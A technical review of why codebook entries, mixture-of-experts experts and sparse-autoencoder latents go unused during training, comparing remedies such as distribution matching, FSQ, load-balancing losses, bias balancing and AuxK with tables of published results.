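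A badly placed entry can be dead even if the encoder never moves. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared quantizers on the outputs of a frozen encoder. An ordinary codebook with 65,536 entries used about 130 of them, or 0.2%. Encoder drift cannot explain these dead entries, so a remedy for drift alone may not be enough.

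The table shows results on FFHQ, a set of face photographs, from the earlier study in which Fang and colleagues proposed reporting usage perplexity alongside utilization. Online clustering replaces inactive entries with encoder outputs that a clustering rule selects. Distribution matching, explained below, is the study's own method.

| Method | Utilization, 16,384 entries | PSNR | Utilization, 100,000 entries | PSNR |
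|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 3.8% | 27.83 | 0.6% | 27.86 |
| Moving averages | 14.0% | 28.39 | 2.7% | 28.43 |
| Online clustering | 11.7% | 27.68 | 3.6% | 27.12 |
| Distribution matching | 100% | 29.03 | 100% | 29.53 |

With ordinary updates, both codebooks had about 600 live entries, even though the larger one had 83,616 more entries in total. Online clustering kept six times as many entries alive in the larger codebook, yet its PSNR was 0.74 decibels lower. In plots from a smaller codebook, most entries sat at the two extremes of the encoder's outputs, far from where most outputs were, which may explain the lower PSNR. On ImageNet, however, online clustering improved PSNR, so its effect depends on the data.

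A codebook updated by moving averages can also use every entry and still reconstruct images poorly. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues tested codebooks of 64 entries with 64 dimensions each on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The moving-average codebook used every entry but had an rFID of 159, while another codebook that used 66% of its entries had a better rFID of 24.

### Smaller and normalized entries

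Another remedy is to search for the closest entry in a smaller space. A learned projection reduces each encoder output to a few dimensions before the lookup, and a second projection restores the original size. The same number of entries then covers the space more densely. Normalization scales encoder outputs and entries to the same length, so an entry can no longer go unused because it is too long or too short. Gu and Diao combined both techniques in their speech codec. They also split each vector into parts with separate codebooks and trained the network for a while with quantization off.

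Lowering the dimension of codebook entries can greatly increase the share that gets used. In the *NSVQ* tests on ImageNet, VQGAN-FC, a version of VQGAN with projected entries, used 1.4% of its 65,536 entries when they had 128 dimensions and all of them when they had eight. Its rFID fell from 5.33 to 2.63.

But fewer dimensions also limit what an entry can represent. Lu and colleagues compared entries with 3 and 64 dimensions on CelebA-HQ, using their largest codebook. VQGAN-FC did better with 3 dimensions, but three methods that kept every entry in use in both settings did better with 64. For one of them, SimVQ, rFID fell from 21.69 with 3 dimensions to 14.37 with 64. Low-dimensional entries therefore seem to help avoid codebook collapse, but to worsen reconstruction when another method already prevents it.

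### Moving the whole codebook at once

SimVQ lets unused entries learn by producing all entries from a fixed list of random vectors multiplied by one learned matrix. A gradient from any entry in use changes the matrix, which moves every entry, including those with no inputs assigned to them.

A shared matrix restricts the codebooks that training can reach. In one dimension, the matrix is a single number that multiplies every fixed vector. If the fixed vectors are 1 and 2, the second entry is always twice the first, so the entries can become 3 and 6 but not 3 and 4.

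The distribution matching in the table above also moves every entry. Fang and colleagues add a loss term that compares the mean and covariance of the codebook with those of the encoder outputs. The codebook's mean and covariance depend on all its entries, so dead ones get a gradient too. The method treats both sets of vectors as normally distributed, an assumption that may not hold for every encoder.

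### Fixed grids

Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) has no learned codebook entries. The encoder produces a few numbers, and the quantizer rounds each to one of a fixed set of levels. Six numbers, three with eight levels and three with five, give 8³ · 5³ = 64,000 combinations. A combination can go unused, but it has no parameters that could become outdated as the encoder changes, and a small change in the encoder can bring it into use.

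The disadvantage of FSQ is that its grid cannot adapt to the data. Suppose two numbers always rise and fall together, so the data lies along a diagonal line. A grid with four levels for each number has 16 points, but only four are near the line, whereas a learned codebook could place all 16 on it. The best learned codebook is always at least as accurate as a grid with the same number of points, but FSQ can still be more accurate in practice if training doesn't find a good codebook. In the *NSVQ* tests on ImageNet, FSQ used all its combinations and had an rFID of 2.80, which was better than ordinary VQGAN (3.74) but worse than SimVQ (2.39).

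### NS-VQ, TransVQ and NSVQ

Three methods from 2026 aim to help the codebook follow a moving encoder. *Beyond Stationarity* introduced two of them, NS-VQ and TransVQ. NS-VQ updates the closest entry as usual and also pulls every other entry towards the encoder output, with a weight of

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

Nearby entries therefore follow the encoder before they lose their inputs. The quantity 2σ² starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% after each pass through the data. An entry at a distance of 5 initially has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so NS-VQ can prevent deaths but will hardly revive an entry that is already far away.

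TransVQ replaces SimVQ's matrix with a small transformer, which lets the entries influence one another. This more flexible map is meant to remove the restriction on which codebooks training can reach, but it requires more computation.

The table gives the rFID of both methods and their main baselines. The CelebA-HQ column is for the largest codebook with 64 dimensions.

| Method | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
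|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC | 26.00 | 0.600 |
| Moving averages | 19.39 | 1.270 |
| SimVQ | 14.37 | 0.551 |
| NS-VQ | 14.01 | 0.561 |
| TransVQ | 13.70 | 0.432 |

On CelebA-HQ, every method except VQGAN-FC used its whole codebook, so codebook usage can't explain the differences among those four. TransVQ came first on both datasets. NS-VQ was slightly ahead of SimVQ on one and slightly behind on the other, and without margins of error the two look about equal. The ImageNet models trained for only four passes through the data, so they might rank differently after full training.

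The third method, NSVQ, comes from largely the same researchers. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole model with a loss similar to NS-VQ's, and replace dead entries after each pass through the data.
2. Freeze the encoder once the commitment term has stopped falling for ten passes.
3. Train the codebook and decoder for three passes without the adversarial loss, which rewards images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.
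4. Restore that loss and continue with the encoder still frozen.

The researchers tested it on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 65,536 entries and the same training budget for every method.

| Version | Utilization | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VQGAN | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| New loss only | 99.1% | 2.58 |
| New loss and replacement | 100% | 2.24 |
| Full NSVQ | 100% | 2.10 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 2.39 |
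| SimVQ with the new loss and freezing | 99.2% | 2.19 |

Most of the improvement over VQGAN came with the jump in utilization. Freezing the encoder then improved rFID from 2.24 to 2.10 without changing utilization. SimVQ also improved, even though its utilization fell slightly. Full NSVQ took about a fifth longer per pass than SimVQ.

Lu and colleagues also trained the same image generator with several tokenizers (a tokenizer is the encoder, quantizer and decoder together). The generated images scored 16.62 with NSVQ, 19.57 with ordinary VQGAN and 20.11 with SimVQ (lower is better). SimVQ's fuller codebook and better reconstructions gave it no advantage in generation, although these scores are fairly noisy because they are based on 5,000 generated images.

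### Full utilization with few dimensions

Zhao and colleagues found that a codebook can lose capacity even when all its entries are in use. They trained WavTokenizer, an audio tokenizer whose encoder outputs have 512 dimensions, on recordings of read speech. When the codebook had 4,096 entries, all of them were used, but four directions accounted for 99% of the variance among them. They call this number of directions the effective dimension, and they call a decline in it dimensional collapse.

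Their explanation uses water-filling, a result from information theory about how to divide a limited number of bits. The steps below use an example with three directions and a codebook of four entries.

1. A choice among four entries carries at most 2 bits.
2. To keep the squared error small, a quantizer should spend its bits on the directions that vary most. A direction with variance λ gets ½ · log₂(λ/D) bits if λ is above a threshold D, the "water level", and none otherwise. D takes whatever value makes the bits add up to 2.
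3. Early in training, suppose the three variances are 4, 2 and 1. The water level is then 0.79, and all three directions get some bits.
4. Autoencoders learn the strongest directions of their data first. Suppose the first two variances grow to 16 and 4 while the third is still 1. The water level rises to 2, and the third direction gets no bits.
5. The quantizer now outputs the same value in the third direction for every input. The reconstruction error pushes the encoder to strengthen that direction, while the commitment term pulls it back towards the constant. In the simplified model that Zhao and colleagues analyse, these forces cancel exactly when β = 1, and the direction never recovers.

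The decoder never receives the third direction, so all of that direction's variance stays in the reconstruction error, and the loss cannot fall below it. Entries added after the direction is lost can only describe the surviving directions more precisely. A codebook that is larger from the start has a lower water level, but it preserves only a few more directions. In a simulation with 64 directions, raising the budget from 10 to 18 bits, or 256 times as many entries, increased the effective dimension from 3 to 5.

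The model assumes a linear encoder and decoder, normally distributed data and an ideal quantizer at every moment. It therefore has no dead entries, which shows that dimensional collapse doesn't require them.

In real networks, the two problems are harder to separate. Ordinary VQGAN had the same pixel error and an effective dimension of 2 with 1,024, 16,384 and 65,536 entries. But its utilization also fell from 82.7% to 2.2%, so the number of live entries grew only from about 850 to 1,440. The runs with replacement are a better test because utilization stayed at about 100% between 1,024 and 16,384 entries. With sixteen times as many live entries, the effective dimension stayed at 3 and rFID improved only from 74.2 to 69.7.

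The proposed fix, autoencoder warm-up, trains the model without quantization until the encoder has learned the weaker directions, and then adds the codebook. The table shows results for VQGAN with replacement, both with and without a 40,000-step warm-up. Every run had 100,000 steps in total, so runs with the warm-up had only 60,000 steps of training with the codebook.

| Entries | Utilization | Effective dimension | rFID |
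|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% → 100% | 3 → 19 | 74.2 → 61.3 |
| 16,384 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 3 → 17 | 69.7 → 50.6 |
| 65,536 | 47.0% → 97.0% | 5 → 18 | 67.9 → 43.9 |

rFID fell by 17%, 27% and 35%. Utilization was already full in the first two rows, so reviving entries cannot explain the improvement there. These two rows are the clearest evidence that reconstruction quality can suffer even when every entry is used. Larger codebooks also became worthwhile again.

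Zhao and colleagues also applied the water-filling formula to the encoder's outputs at the end of each warm-up to predict how many directions would survive. In all 24 combinations of warm-up length and codebook size, the final effective dimension did not exceed the estimate.

Effective dimension is a less reliable guide to image quality. With 16,384 entries, a warm-up of 5,000 steps gave an effective dimension of 7 and an rFID of 51.4, almost as good as the result with 17 dimensions. Removing the commitment term while keeping replacement raised the effective dimension of the 1,024-entry codebook from 3 to 22, but rFID got slightly worse. Most of the gain seems to come from the first few extra dimensions, with very little from the next ten. Warm-up may also help in other ways, for example by giving k-means a more settled encoder.

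The audio results are less clear-cut than the headline example. For the 4,096-entry codebook with full utilization, warm-up raised the effective dimension from 4 to 11, but PESQ, a standard score for speech quality, fell from 2.34 to 2.28. The error in the sound's frequency spectrum also fell slightly, which is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that four dimensions were enough for so few entries. With 8,192 and 16,384 entries, PESQ rose by 11% and 14%, but utilization also rose from 16.9% and 8.4% to 100%, so the gains could come from live entries, extra dimensions or both. Each audio result is also from a single run, and the rule for replacing entries differed between the runs with and without warm-up.

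### Which remedies improve reconstruction

The frozen-encoder study by Fang and colleagues is the fairest comparison of quantizers, because each received the same inputs and had 65,536 possible codes. After training each quantizer, they adapted the decoder to it. The quantization error in the table is the average squared distance between an encoder output and its replacement.

| Quantizer | Utilization | Quantization error | rFID |
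|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary codebook | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Online clustering | 13.5% | 0.280 | 1.38 |
| FSQ | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| Moving averages | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| Distribution matching (a newer version) | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |

A moving-average codebook with a third of its entries unused outperformed an FSQ grid with none unused. The frozen encoder put FSQ at a disadvantage, since an encoder can normally learn to fit the grid. But FSQ also performed worse than the best learned codebooks in the *NSVQ* tests, where the encoder was free to adapt. Across all 13 quantizers, rFID had a rank correlation of 0.996 with quantization error and −0.54 with utilization.

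Moving a dead codebook entry into a group of varied inputs that share one entry will reduce the error. A codebook with the lowest possible error therefore has no dead entries, unless fewer entries can already reproduce the data exactly. Using every entry doesn't guarantee the lowest error, however, because the entries can still be badly placed.

Distribution matching and shared maps have the best record, with full utilization and clearly better reconstructions than ordinary codebooks in each of the comparisons above. Low-dimensional entries and FSQ are simple and effective against severe collapse, but they limit how good the codebook can become. Moving averages usually help, although on ImageNet in *Beyond Stationarity* they did worse than ordinary VQGAN. Replacement and online clustering are the most likely to raise the number of entries in use without much benefit, because they give an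 entry inputs without ensuring that its position is useful. Replacement works better alongside other remedies, as in NSVQ and in the warm-up runs. Warm-up and late freezing of the encoder can improve the images even when utilization is already full.

Quantization error is a fair way to compare tokenizers only when they use the same encoder. If an encoder's outputs are halved and the codebook entries are halved too, the error falls to a quarter, but the decoder receives as much information as before. Reconstruction quality on images or recordings that were not in the training data is a better way to compare tokenizers with different encoders.

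## Experiments on unused experts

An unused expert wastes more than an unused codebook entry because it can hold millions of parameters. Most remedies change the router rather than the expert's weights, so that the expert receives tokens and can learn from them. They spread tokens across experts well, which usually improves the model. But spreading tokens does not guarantee that the experts learn different things, and some researchers suspect that it makes them more alike.

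### Top-k routing and the load-balancing loss

Under top-k routing, the router scores all N experts and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and sums their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

The standard remedy for uneven use is a load-balancing loss, which the training software computes for each batch and adds to the main loss:

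load-balancing loss = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

Here f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α, commonly 0.01, sets the strength of the loss.

Suppose a layer has eight experts and top-1 routing. With even use, every f_i and every P_i is 1/8, so the sum is 8 · 1/64 = 1/8 and the loss is α. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the sum is 1 and the loss is 8α. At α = 0.01, the two losses differ by only 0.07, while a language model's main loss is typically between 2 and 3.

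The shares f_i are counts, which a tiny change in the router almost never alters, so the gradient comes only from the probabilities. For one token, the gradient with respect to expert j's score is

α · N · p_j · (f_j − F), with F = Σ f_i · p_i

where p_j is the token's probability for expert j. The optimizer lowers the scores of experts with a load above F and raises the others. An idle expert has f_j = 0, so its score rises, but the push is proportional to p_j. If one expert takes every token with a probability of 0.3 and the other seven have 0.1 each, the gradient for each idle expert is −0.24α. If the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.01, it is about −0.07α. The loss therefore does least for the experts that the router is least likely to choose.

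### Adjusting a bias instead

Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024 that needs no extra loss. It adds a bias b_i to each expert's score when the layer picks the top k. After every batch, the training software applies a simple rule:

- if expert i had less than an even share of the load, add γ to b_i
- if it had more, subtract γ from b_i

The step size γ is small, such as 0.001. Suppose one of eight experts takes every token and always scores 0.5 higher than the second-highest expert. Each batch lowers the top expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the second's by 0.001, so the gap closes after 250 batches if the router itself doesn't change. Unlike with the loss, the speed doesn't depend on the idle expert's probability.

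The load-balancing loss can also conflict with the main loss. If an overloaded expert is the best one for a token, the main loss tends to change the router's weights to raise that expert's score, while the load-balancing loss changes the same weights to lower it. The load-balancing gradient disappears only when the loads are exactly even. The bias, by contrast, changes by a fixed rule, so only the main loss trains the router's weights. In the version that Ahrac and colleagues tested, the bias affects which experts the layer picks but not the weights on their outputs. It can still send a token to a worse expert, but without changing what the router has learned about that token.

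### Training with and without balancing

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues made an early test of balancing on a language model with 256 experts, four of them active for each input. They measured test perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better (it is unrelated to a codebook's usage perplexity). Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load and the perplexity was 39.8. With their two balancing losses, the busiest expert had 1.14 times the average load and the perplexity was 35.6. The perplexity stayed between 35.6 and 35.7 when they varied the strength of the losses a hundredfold.

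A balanced model with 32 experts had a perplexity of 39.7, so the unbalanced model gained almost nothing from having 224 more. This is consistent with the unbalanced model's loads, whose coefficient of variation was 3.01, the same as if about 25 experts shared the work equally and the other 231 did nothing.

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a modern language model, using the load-balancing loss above with α = 0.01. Without this loss, the first mixture-of-experts layer initially sent every token to the same expert. Later a second expert received some tokens, but the others remained "dead weights" that took up memory. The model trained with the load-balancing loss had lower training and validation losses after only a few billion tokens. The comparison of training losses is fair because the plotted values leave out the balancing term. The paper does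 not quantify the improvement.

*Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) reports a smaller experiment in which load balancing barely changed perplexity. The model was about the size of GPT-2 small, with four experts per layer and two active at a time, and its router chose experts for a whole sequence of text instead of for each token. Without a load-balancing loss, some experts in the early and late layers fell out of use, but perplexity was 10.674, compared with 10.667 with the loss.

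Dead experts could have done little harm to this model. An ordinary network with the same number of active parameters had a perplexity of 10.831, so having four experts to choose from had lowered perplexity by only 0.16. In Shazeer and colleagues' experiment, going from four experts, all of them always active, to 256 lowered it by more than 9.

Balance may also depend on the router's design. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with 0.9 billion parameters and 16 experts per layer. Removing the load-balancing loss made training more erratic when every layer had its own router. When each block of four layers shared a router, training went smoothly without the loss and reached a perplexity of 12.29, compared with 12.91 for separate routers trained with the loss.

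They also trained two models without a load-balancing loss, each with 16 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer. The model with separate routers averaged 48.4% on 12 tests, and the one with shared routers averaged 50.3%. Training a fairly large model without the loss is therefore possible, although these two runs don't show how much the loss would have helped.

### Comparing the balancing methods

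Ahrac and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using several balancing methods. Each layer had 64 experts, six of them active per token, plus two that were always active. The table gives perplexity on web text and MaxVio, the busiest expert's excess load relative to the average.

| Method | Perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | 20.54 | 0.526 |
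| Bias | 20.40 | 0.084 |
| Bias and a per-sequence loss | 20.44 | 0.102 |
| K-means router with bias | 21.01 | 0.037 |

The bias balanced the load much more evenly than the loss did, which matters for speed. The busiest expert had about 8% more work than the average with the bias and 53% more with the loss. Perplexity differed by less than 1%, with one run per method.

The k-means router has no learned weights. For each expert, it scores a token by its similarity to a running average of the tokens that expert has processed. It had the most even loads but the worst perplexity, mainly because it did worse on rare tokens. Beyond a certain point, balancing the loads further evidently does not improve the model.

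*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* found the opposite, with the loss outperforming the bias. In a model with 746 million parameters, average accuracy on seven tests was 54.0% with the loss and 50.8% with the bias. With 10.3 billion parameters, it was 66.3% with the loss and 64.3% with the bias. The step size is unlikely to explain the gap, because a step ten times larger gave 50.6% in the smaller model. Two of the seven tests account for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gap, and the larger bias run used a different batch size from the other runs. The two studies also differ in data, architecture and measure of quality, so neither method is a safe default on this evidence.

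A third approach, expert choice, guarantees even loads by letting each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found it about 20% faster than top-k routing with a load-balancing loss, but after training on the same number of tokens, it did worse on every test they plotted. Expert choice is also awkward for generating text, because an expert can't compare tokens that the model hasn't produced yet.

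### How many tokens to balance over

The effect of a load-balancing loss depends on which tokens are counted in the shares f_i. Suppose a batch has two sequences of equal length, one of code and one of poetry, and a layer with two experts sends all the code to one and all the poetry to the other, each with a probability of 1. Over the whole batch, each expert receives half the tokens, so the loss is α, the value for even use. If the loss is computed for each sequence separately, one expert receives all the tokens in each sequence and the loss is 2α. Balancing per sequence therefore penalizes experts for specializing by topic.

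Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches, which the devices process separately. A micro-batch may hold only a few documents, so balancing within it can have nearly the same effect as balancing per sequence. Balancing over the global batch, which combines all the micro-batches for one update, gives experts more room to specialize, but the devices have to share their counts. According to Li, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, balances over the global batch so that experts in common skills can emerge.

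In Ahrac and colleagues' runs, adding a per-sequence loss to the bias method, as the DeepSeek-V3 language model does, raised perplexity only slightly, from 20.40 to 20.44. The loss is meant to prevent bottlenecks within individual sequences, which MaxVio over a whole batch doesn't measure. The runs also do not show how balancing over micro-batches compares with balancing over the global batch.

### Can a dead expert recover?

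An unused expert can come back into use without having learned anything in the meantime, because the earlier layers and the other experts' scores keep changing. Its death is therefore not necessarily permanent, although the router's feedback loop is often said to make it so.

Fan and colleagues plotted the activity of every expert in their model without a load-balancing loss and saw some recover after falling out of use. In the OLMoE test, which also had no load balancing, the second expert in the first layer began to receive tokens, but the rest stayed idle.

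Load balancing may make dead experts more likely to recover. In *E = T·H/(O+B)*, Zhang (2026) used a load-balancing loss to train a classifier with 16 experts on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The number of dead experts peaked at 12 after 10 passes through the data and fell to 4 after 80. Zhang reports that in a separate test without a load-balancing loss, the number stayed at 12.

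The fall from 12 to 4 is weaker evidence of revival than it sounds:

- Zhang counts an expert as dead if it handles less than 1% of the test images. At the peak, the same table lists 12 of the 16 experts as active, so at least eight of the 12 "dead" experts were still in use.
- The training procedure assigned images to experts at random for the first 15 passes. At the peak, the experts were therefore probably all still learning, even if the router rarely chose them in tests.
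- With 32 experts, 25 were dead after 40 passes despite the load-balancing loss.

Zhang also trained language models in which no expert died, but their perplexities ranged from about 7,000 to 38,000, so they had barely learned to predict text. These results are weak evidence about experts in a working language model.

These experiments are enough to refute the claim that a dead expert never returns, because one clear recovery would disprove it. They can't show how often dead experts recover in a large model. In Fan and colleagues' model, an expert had to outscore only two of its three rivals to be active, whereas an expert in Kimi K2 has to outscore 376 of 383.

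In the same small model, Fan and colleagues found that routers with frozen random weights did slightly better than learned routers when choosing experts for each token, with a perplexity of 9.81 compared with 9.91. In Gu and colleagues' larger models, frozen random routers did much worse than learned ones, with a perplexity of 16.14 compared with 12.91.

### Balance and specialization

Balancing gives every expert tokens to learn from and keeps the hardware busy, but it may also force experts to be alike. Muennighoff and colleagues used the load-balancing loss but would like to remove it, because it makes the model use all experts about equally. Some knowledge is useful for far more tokens than other knowledge, so they would prefer the model to learn which experts to use most.

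Spreading the load evenly does not by itself make experts distinct. Fan and colleagues also tried a router that used new random weights at every step to pick experts, which balanced the load but gave no expert a consistent kind of token to learn from. The model's perplexity was 11.75, worse than the 10.83 of an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters. Zhang mentions output similarities of up to 99% between experts in well-balanced models, but gives no source for the figure.

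Ahrac and colleagues give more direct evidence that the load-balancing loss reduces specialization. In three layers, they measured how similar the router's weight vectors for different experts were, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average similarity was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias. They explain that the loss gives every vector a gradient from every token, so all the vectors can absorb the same average token.

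There are two reasons to doubt that this shows experts becoming alike. First, the run with the load-balancing loss also had a router z-loss, which penalizes large scores. The z-loss pushes all of a token's scores down together, which moves every router vector in the same direction. The pushes from the load-balancing loss add up to zero across experts, at least before the optimizer rescales them, so the z-loss may explain much of the similarity. Second, a component shared by all the router vectors adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change which experts the router selects, so the experts themselves could still be very different.

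Other results suggest that balanced experts do learn different things. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE with the load-balancing loss and found that the finished model's experts specialize in particular subjects and vocabulary. Shazeer and colleagues' balanced models all used four active experts, but perplexity fell from 39.7 with 32 experts in total to 35.7 with 256 and 34.1 with 4,096. If the extra experts had been copies, adding them would not have helped. The gains shrank quickly, though, so many of the 4,096 may have been partly redundant.

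Experts with similar loads can also differ in how well they perform. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* kept the load-balancing loss but gave more weight to the errors of experts with high losses. This raised the 10.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 66.3% to 67.7%. When the researchers sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the damage was 4.3% smaller than in the ordinary model. Some experts in the ordinary model had evidently been undertrained for tokens they might receive, even though the loads were balanced.

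Load figures also don't show idle neurons inside a busy expert. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) examined three language models and found that most neurons in the chosen experts had activations close to zero for any given token. They then trained models that use only the most active neurons in each chosen expert, and tried adding a second load-balancing loss to spread activity more evenly across neurons. In the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, the second loss raised average accuracy on ten tests from 51.8% to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one test, so it is unclear whether using the neurons more evenly improved the model.

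## Experiments on dead dictionary latents

Researchers can now keep most latents alive in sparse autoencoders for language models. The same methods have failed on some protein and genomic models, where most latents can be dead before training starts. Even where the methods work, a dictionary with fewer dead latents sometimes describes the model under study less well.

### How a sparse autoencoder trains

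For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes its latents z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each row of W_enc holds one latent's encoder weights. The matching column of W_dec is the latent's dictionary entry, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The encoder subtracts a shared bias b from every input, and the decoder adds it back. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², often with an L1 penalty on z. A TopK autoencoder omits this penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

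The shared bias gets a gradient from every input, even when most latents are off, because it is part of every reconstruction.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model using resampling, which periodically gives each dead latent new weights that point towards inputs with a high reconstruction error. If the new encoder weights point in the same direction as x − b for such an input, the latent's sum is positive there, so it can fire and learn. This resembles overwriting a dead codebook entry with a recent encoder output, except that resampling favours inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

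A resampled latent can die again, and some designs keep losing latents despite regular resets. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their baseline was a gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Up to 63% of the baseline's 32,768 latents still ended up dead at one location in the language model Pythia-1B, and up to 84% at one in SmolLM3-3B.

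Ghost gradients were meant to help dead latents at every training step instead of at intervals. The method builds a second reconstruction from the dead latents and backpropagates its error, so they get a gradient even though they contribute nothing to the real output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) reported that the company's implementation had contained a bug that helped. The method greatly improved results on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones.

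Two months later, a training recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The recipe starts the L1 penalty at zero and raises it to full strength over the first 5% of training. A full penalty from the start would push activations down before the latents had learned anything useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had no trouble with dead latents in L1 autoencoders trained on artificial data, as long as they raised the penalty gradually.

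### AuxK

In experiments on GPT-2 and models of the GPT-4 family, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of latents died if they took no precautions. They introduced two. First, they set each latent's encoder weights equal to its dictionary entry at the start, so that the latent responds to the same direction it writes. Second, they added the auxiliary loss now known as AuxK, which works as follows for each input:

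1. Compute the residual e = x − x̂, the part of the input that the live latents missed.
2. Pick the dead latents with the largest sums, up to 512 of them.
3. Use only these latents to build a reconstruction ê of the residual.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by 1/32, to the loss.

AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. To see which latents it can help, suppose that all biases are zero, the input is (3, 1), and the live latents reconstruct it as (3, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 1). A dead latent with encoder weights (0, 0.5) and dictionary entry (0, 1) has a sum of 0.5, too small to be selected over a live latent whose sum is 3. AuxK uses the dead latent anyway, and its output of (0, 0.5) covers half the residual. The gradient therefore raises the latent's sum, which may eventually be large enough to enter the top k.

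A dead latent with encoder weights (0, −0.5) has a sum of −0.5. The ReLU sets this to zero before the latent contributes to ê, so AuxK gives it no gradient. AuxK therefore helps latents whose sums are positive but too small to be among the top k, but it can't directly help those whose sums are always negative.

### Death rates in large dictionaries

The largest early dictionaries had very different death rates. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and 7% of them were dead, leaving nearly 15 million live. They note that an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, published a few weeks earlier, had only 12 million live ones, so about 65% were dead. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens.

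This comparison does not isolate the effect of AuxK, because the two teams studied different language models and used different activation functions. More recent results help fill this gap. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*. A cross-layer transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of one feed-forward layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The table compares these transcoders with the earlier dictionaries and with the TopK baseline from *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. JumpReLU, which appears in one row, gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing.

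| Model studied | Total latents | Method | Window in tokens | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | L1 penalty | 10 million | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK with AuxK | 10 million | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | TopK with AuxK | 8 million | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | JumpReLU with another auxiliary loss | 8 million | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | TopK without AuxK | 40 million | 80–88% |

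The Llama dictionary has the highest death rate even though its window is the longest, which should make it easier for a latent to count as live. The missing AuxK loss is a likely reason. Training length may also matter, because the Llama run used about 400 million tokens and the GPT-4 run used 40 billion. The paper attributes the dead latents to TopK itself, but its baseline omits the AuxK loss normally used with TopK.

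Zhuo and colleagues also got better reconstruction with TopK than with JumpReLU. TopK left 27% of the variance unexplained with 360 active latents per token, and JumpReLU left 32% with 452. The two methods choose latents differently, so dead latents may account for only part of the gap. When the JumpReLU penalty reduced the number of active latents too quickly, a large fraction of latents died, which fits the evidence from L1 autoencoders that the penalty should rise gradually.

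### Why AuxK fails on some models

Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with the same design and auxiliary loss on several kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. The researchers attribute the difference to AlphaFold3's much higher γ, the size of the average activation compared with the variation around it.

In the synthetic experiments, latents that were dead only because other latents had larger sums recovered fairly quickly, with or without AuxK. Latents whose sums were always negative recovered only after the shared bias b had learned the average.

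The bias approached the average more slowly when the average was larger. At a γ of 5 or less, it covered about 99% of the distance in 200,000 steps. At a γ of about 20, it covered about 90% in two million steps, and at 30 or more, only 50–70%.

Live latents learn the average much faster than the bias does. Suppose one dimension of the activations is always close to 1,000. Raising a latent's weight on that dimension by 0.001 raises its sum by 1. If the latent's weight there is −0.01, the bias would have to move by 100 to have the same effect. Once the live latents reproduce the average, they reduce the reconstruction error that would otherwise have pushed the bias towards it, so the bias slows down further.

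AuxK did not make the bias move noticeably faster, but it reduced the number of live latents whose sums fell below zero and that died as their activations shrank during training. It gives latents that are losing the competition a gradient while their sums are still positive, which helps keep the sums positive. At a γ of 10 to 20, these later deaths are a large share of the lasting deaths, so preventing them can determine whether the dictionary recovers. At a γ of 30 or more, most of the latents with negative sums were dead from the start, and AuxK helps less.

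One of the paper's results fits this account less well. In a synthetic run with a γ of 40, AuxK brought dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps, while the autoencoder without it had not recovered after two million. AuxK can therefore still revive latents when the average is large, but a large average makes recovery slow and unreliable. On real models, AuxK left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst cases.

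### Mean-centring and whitening

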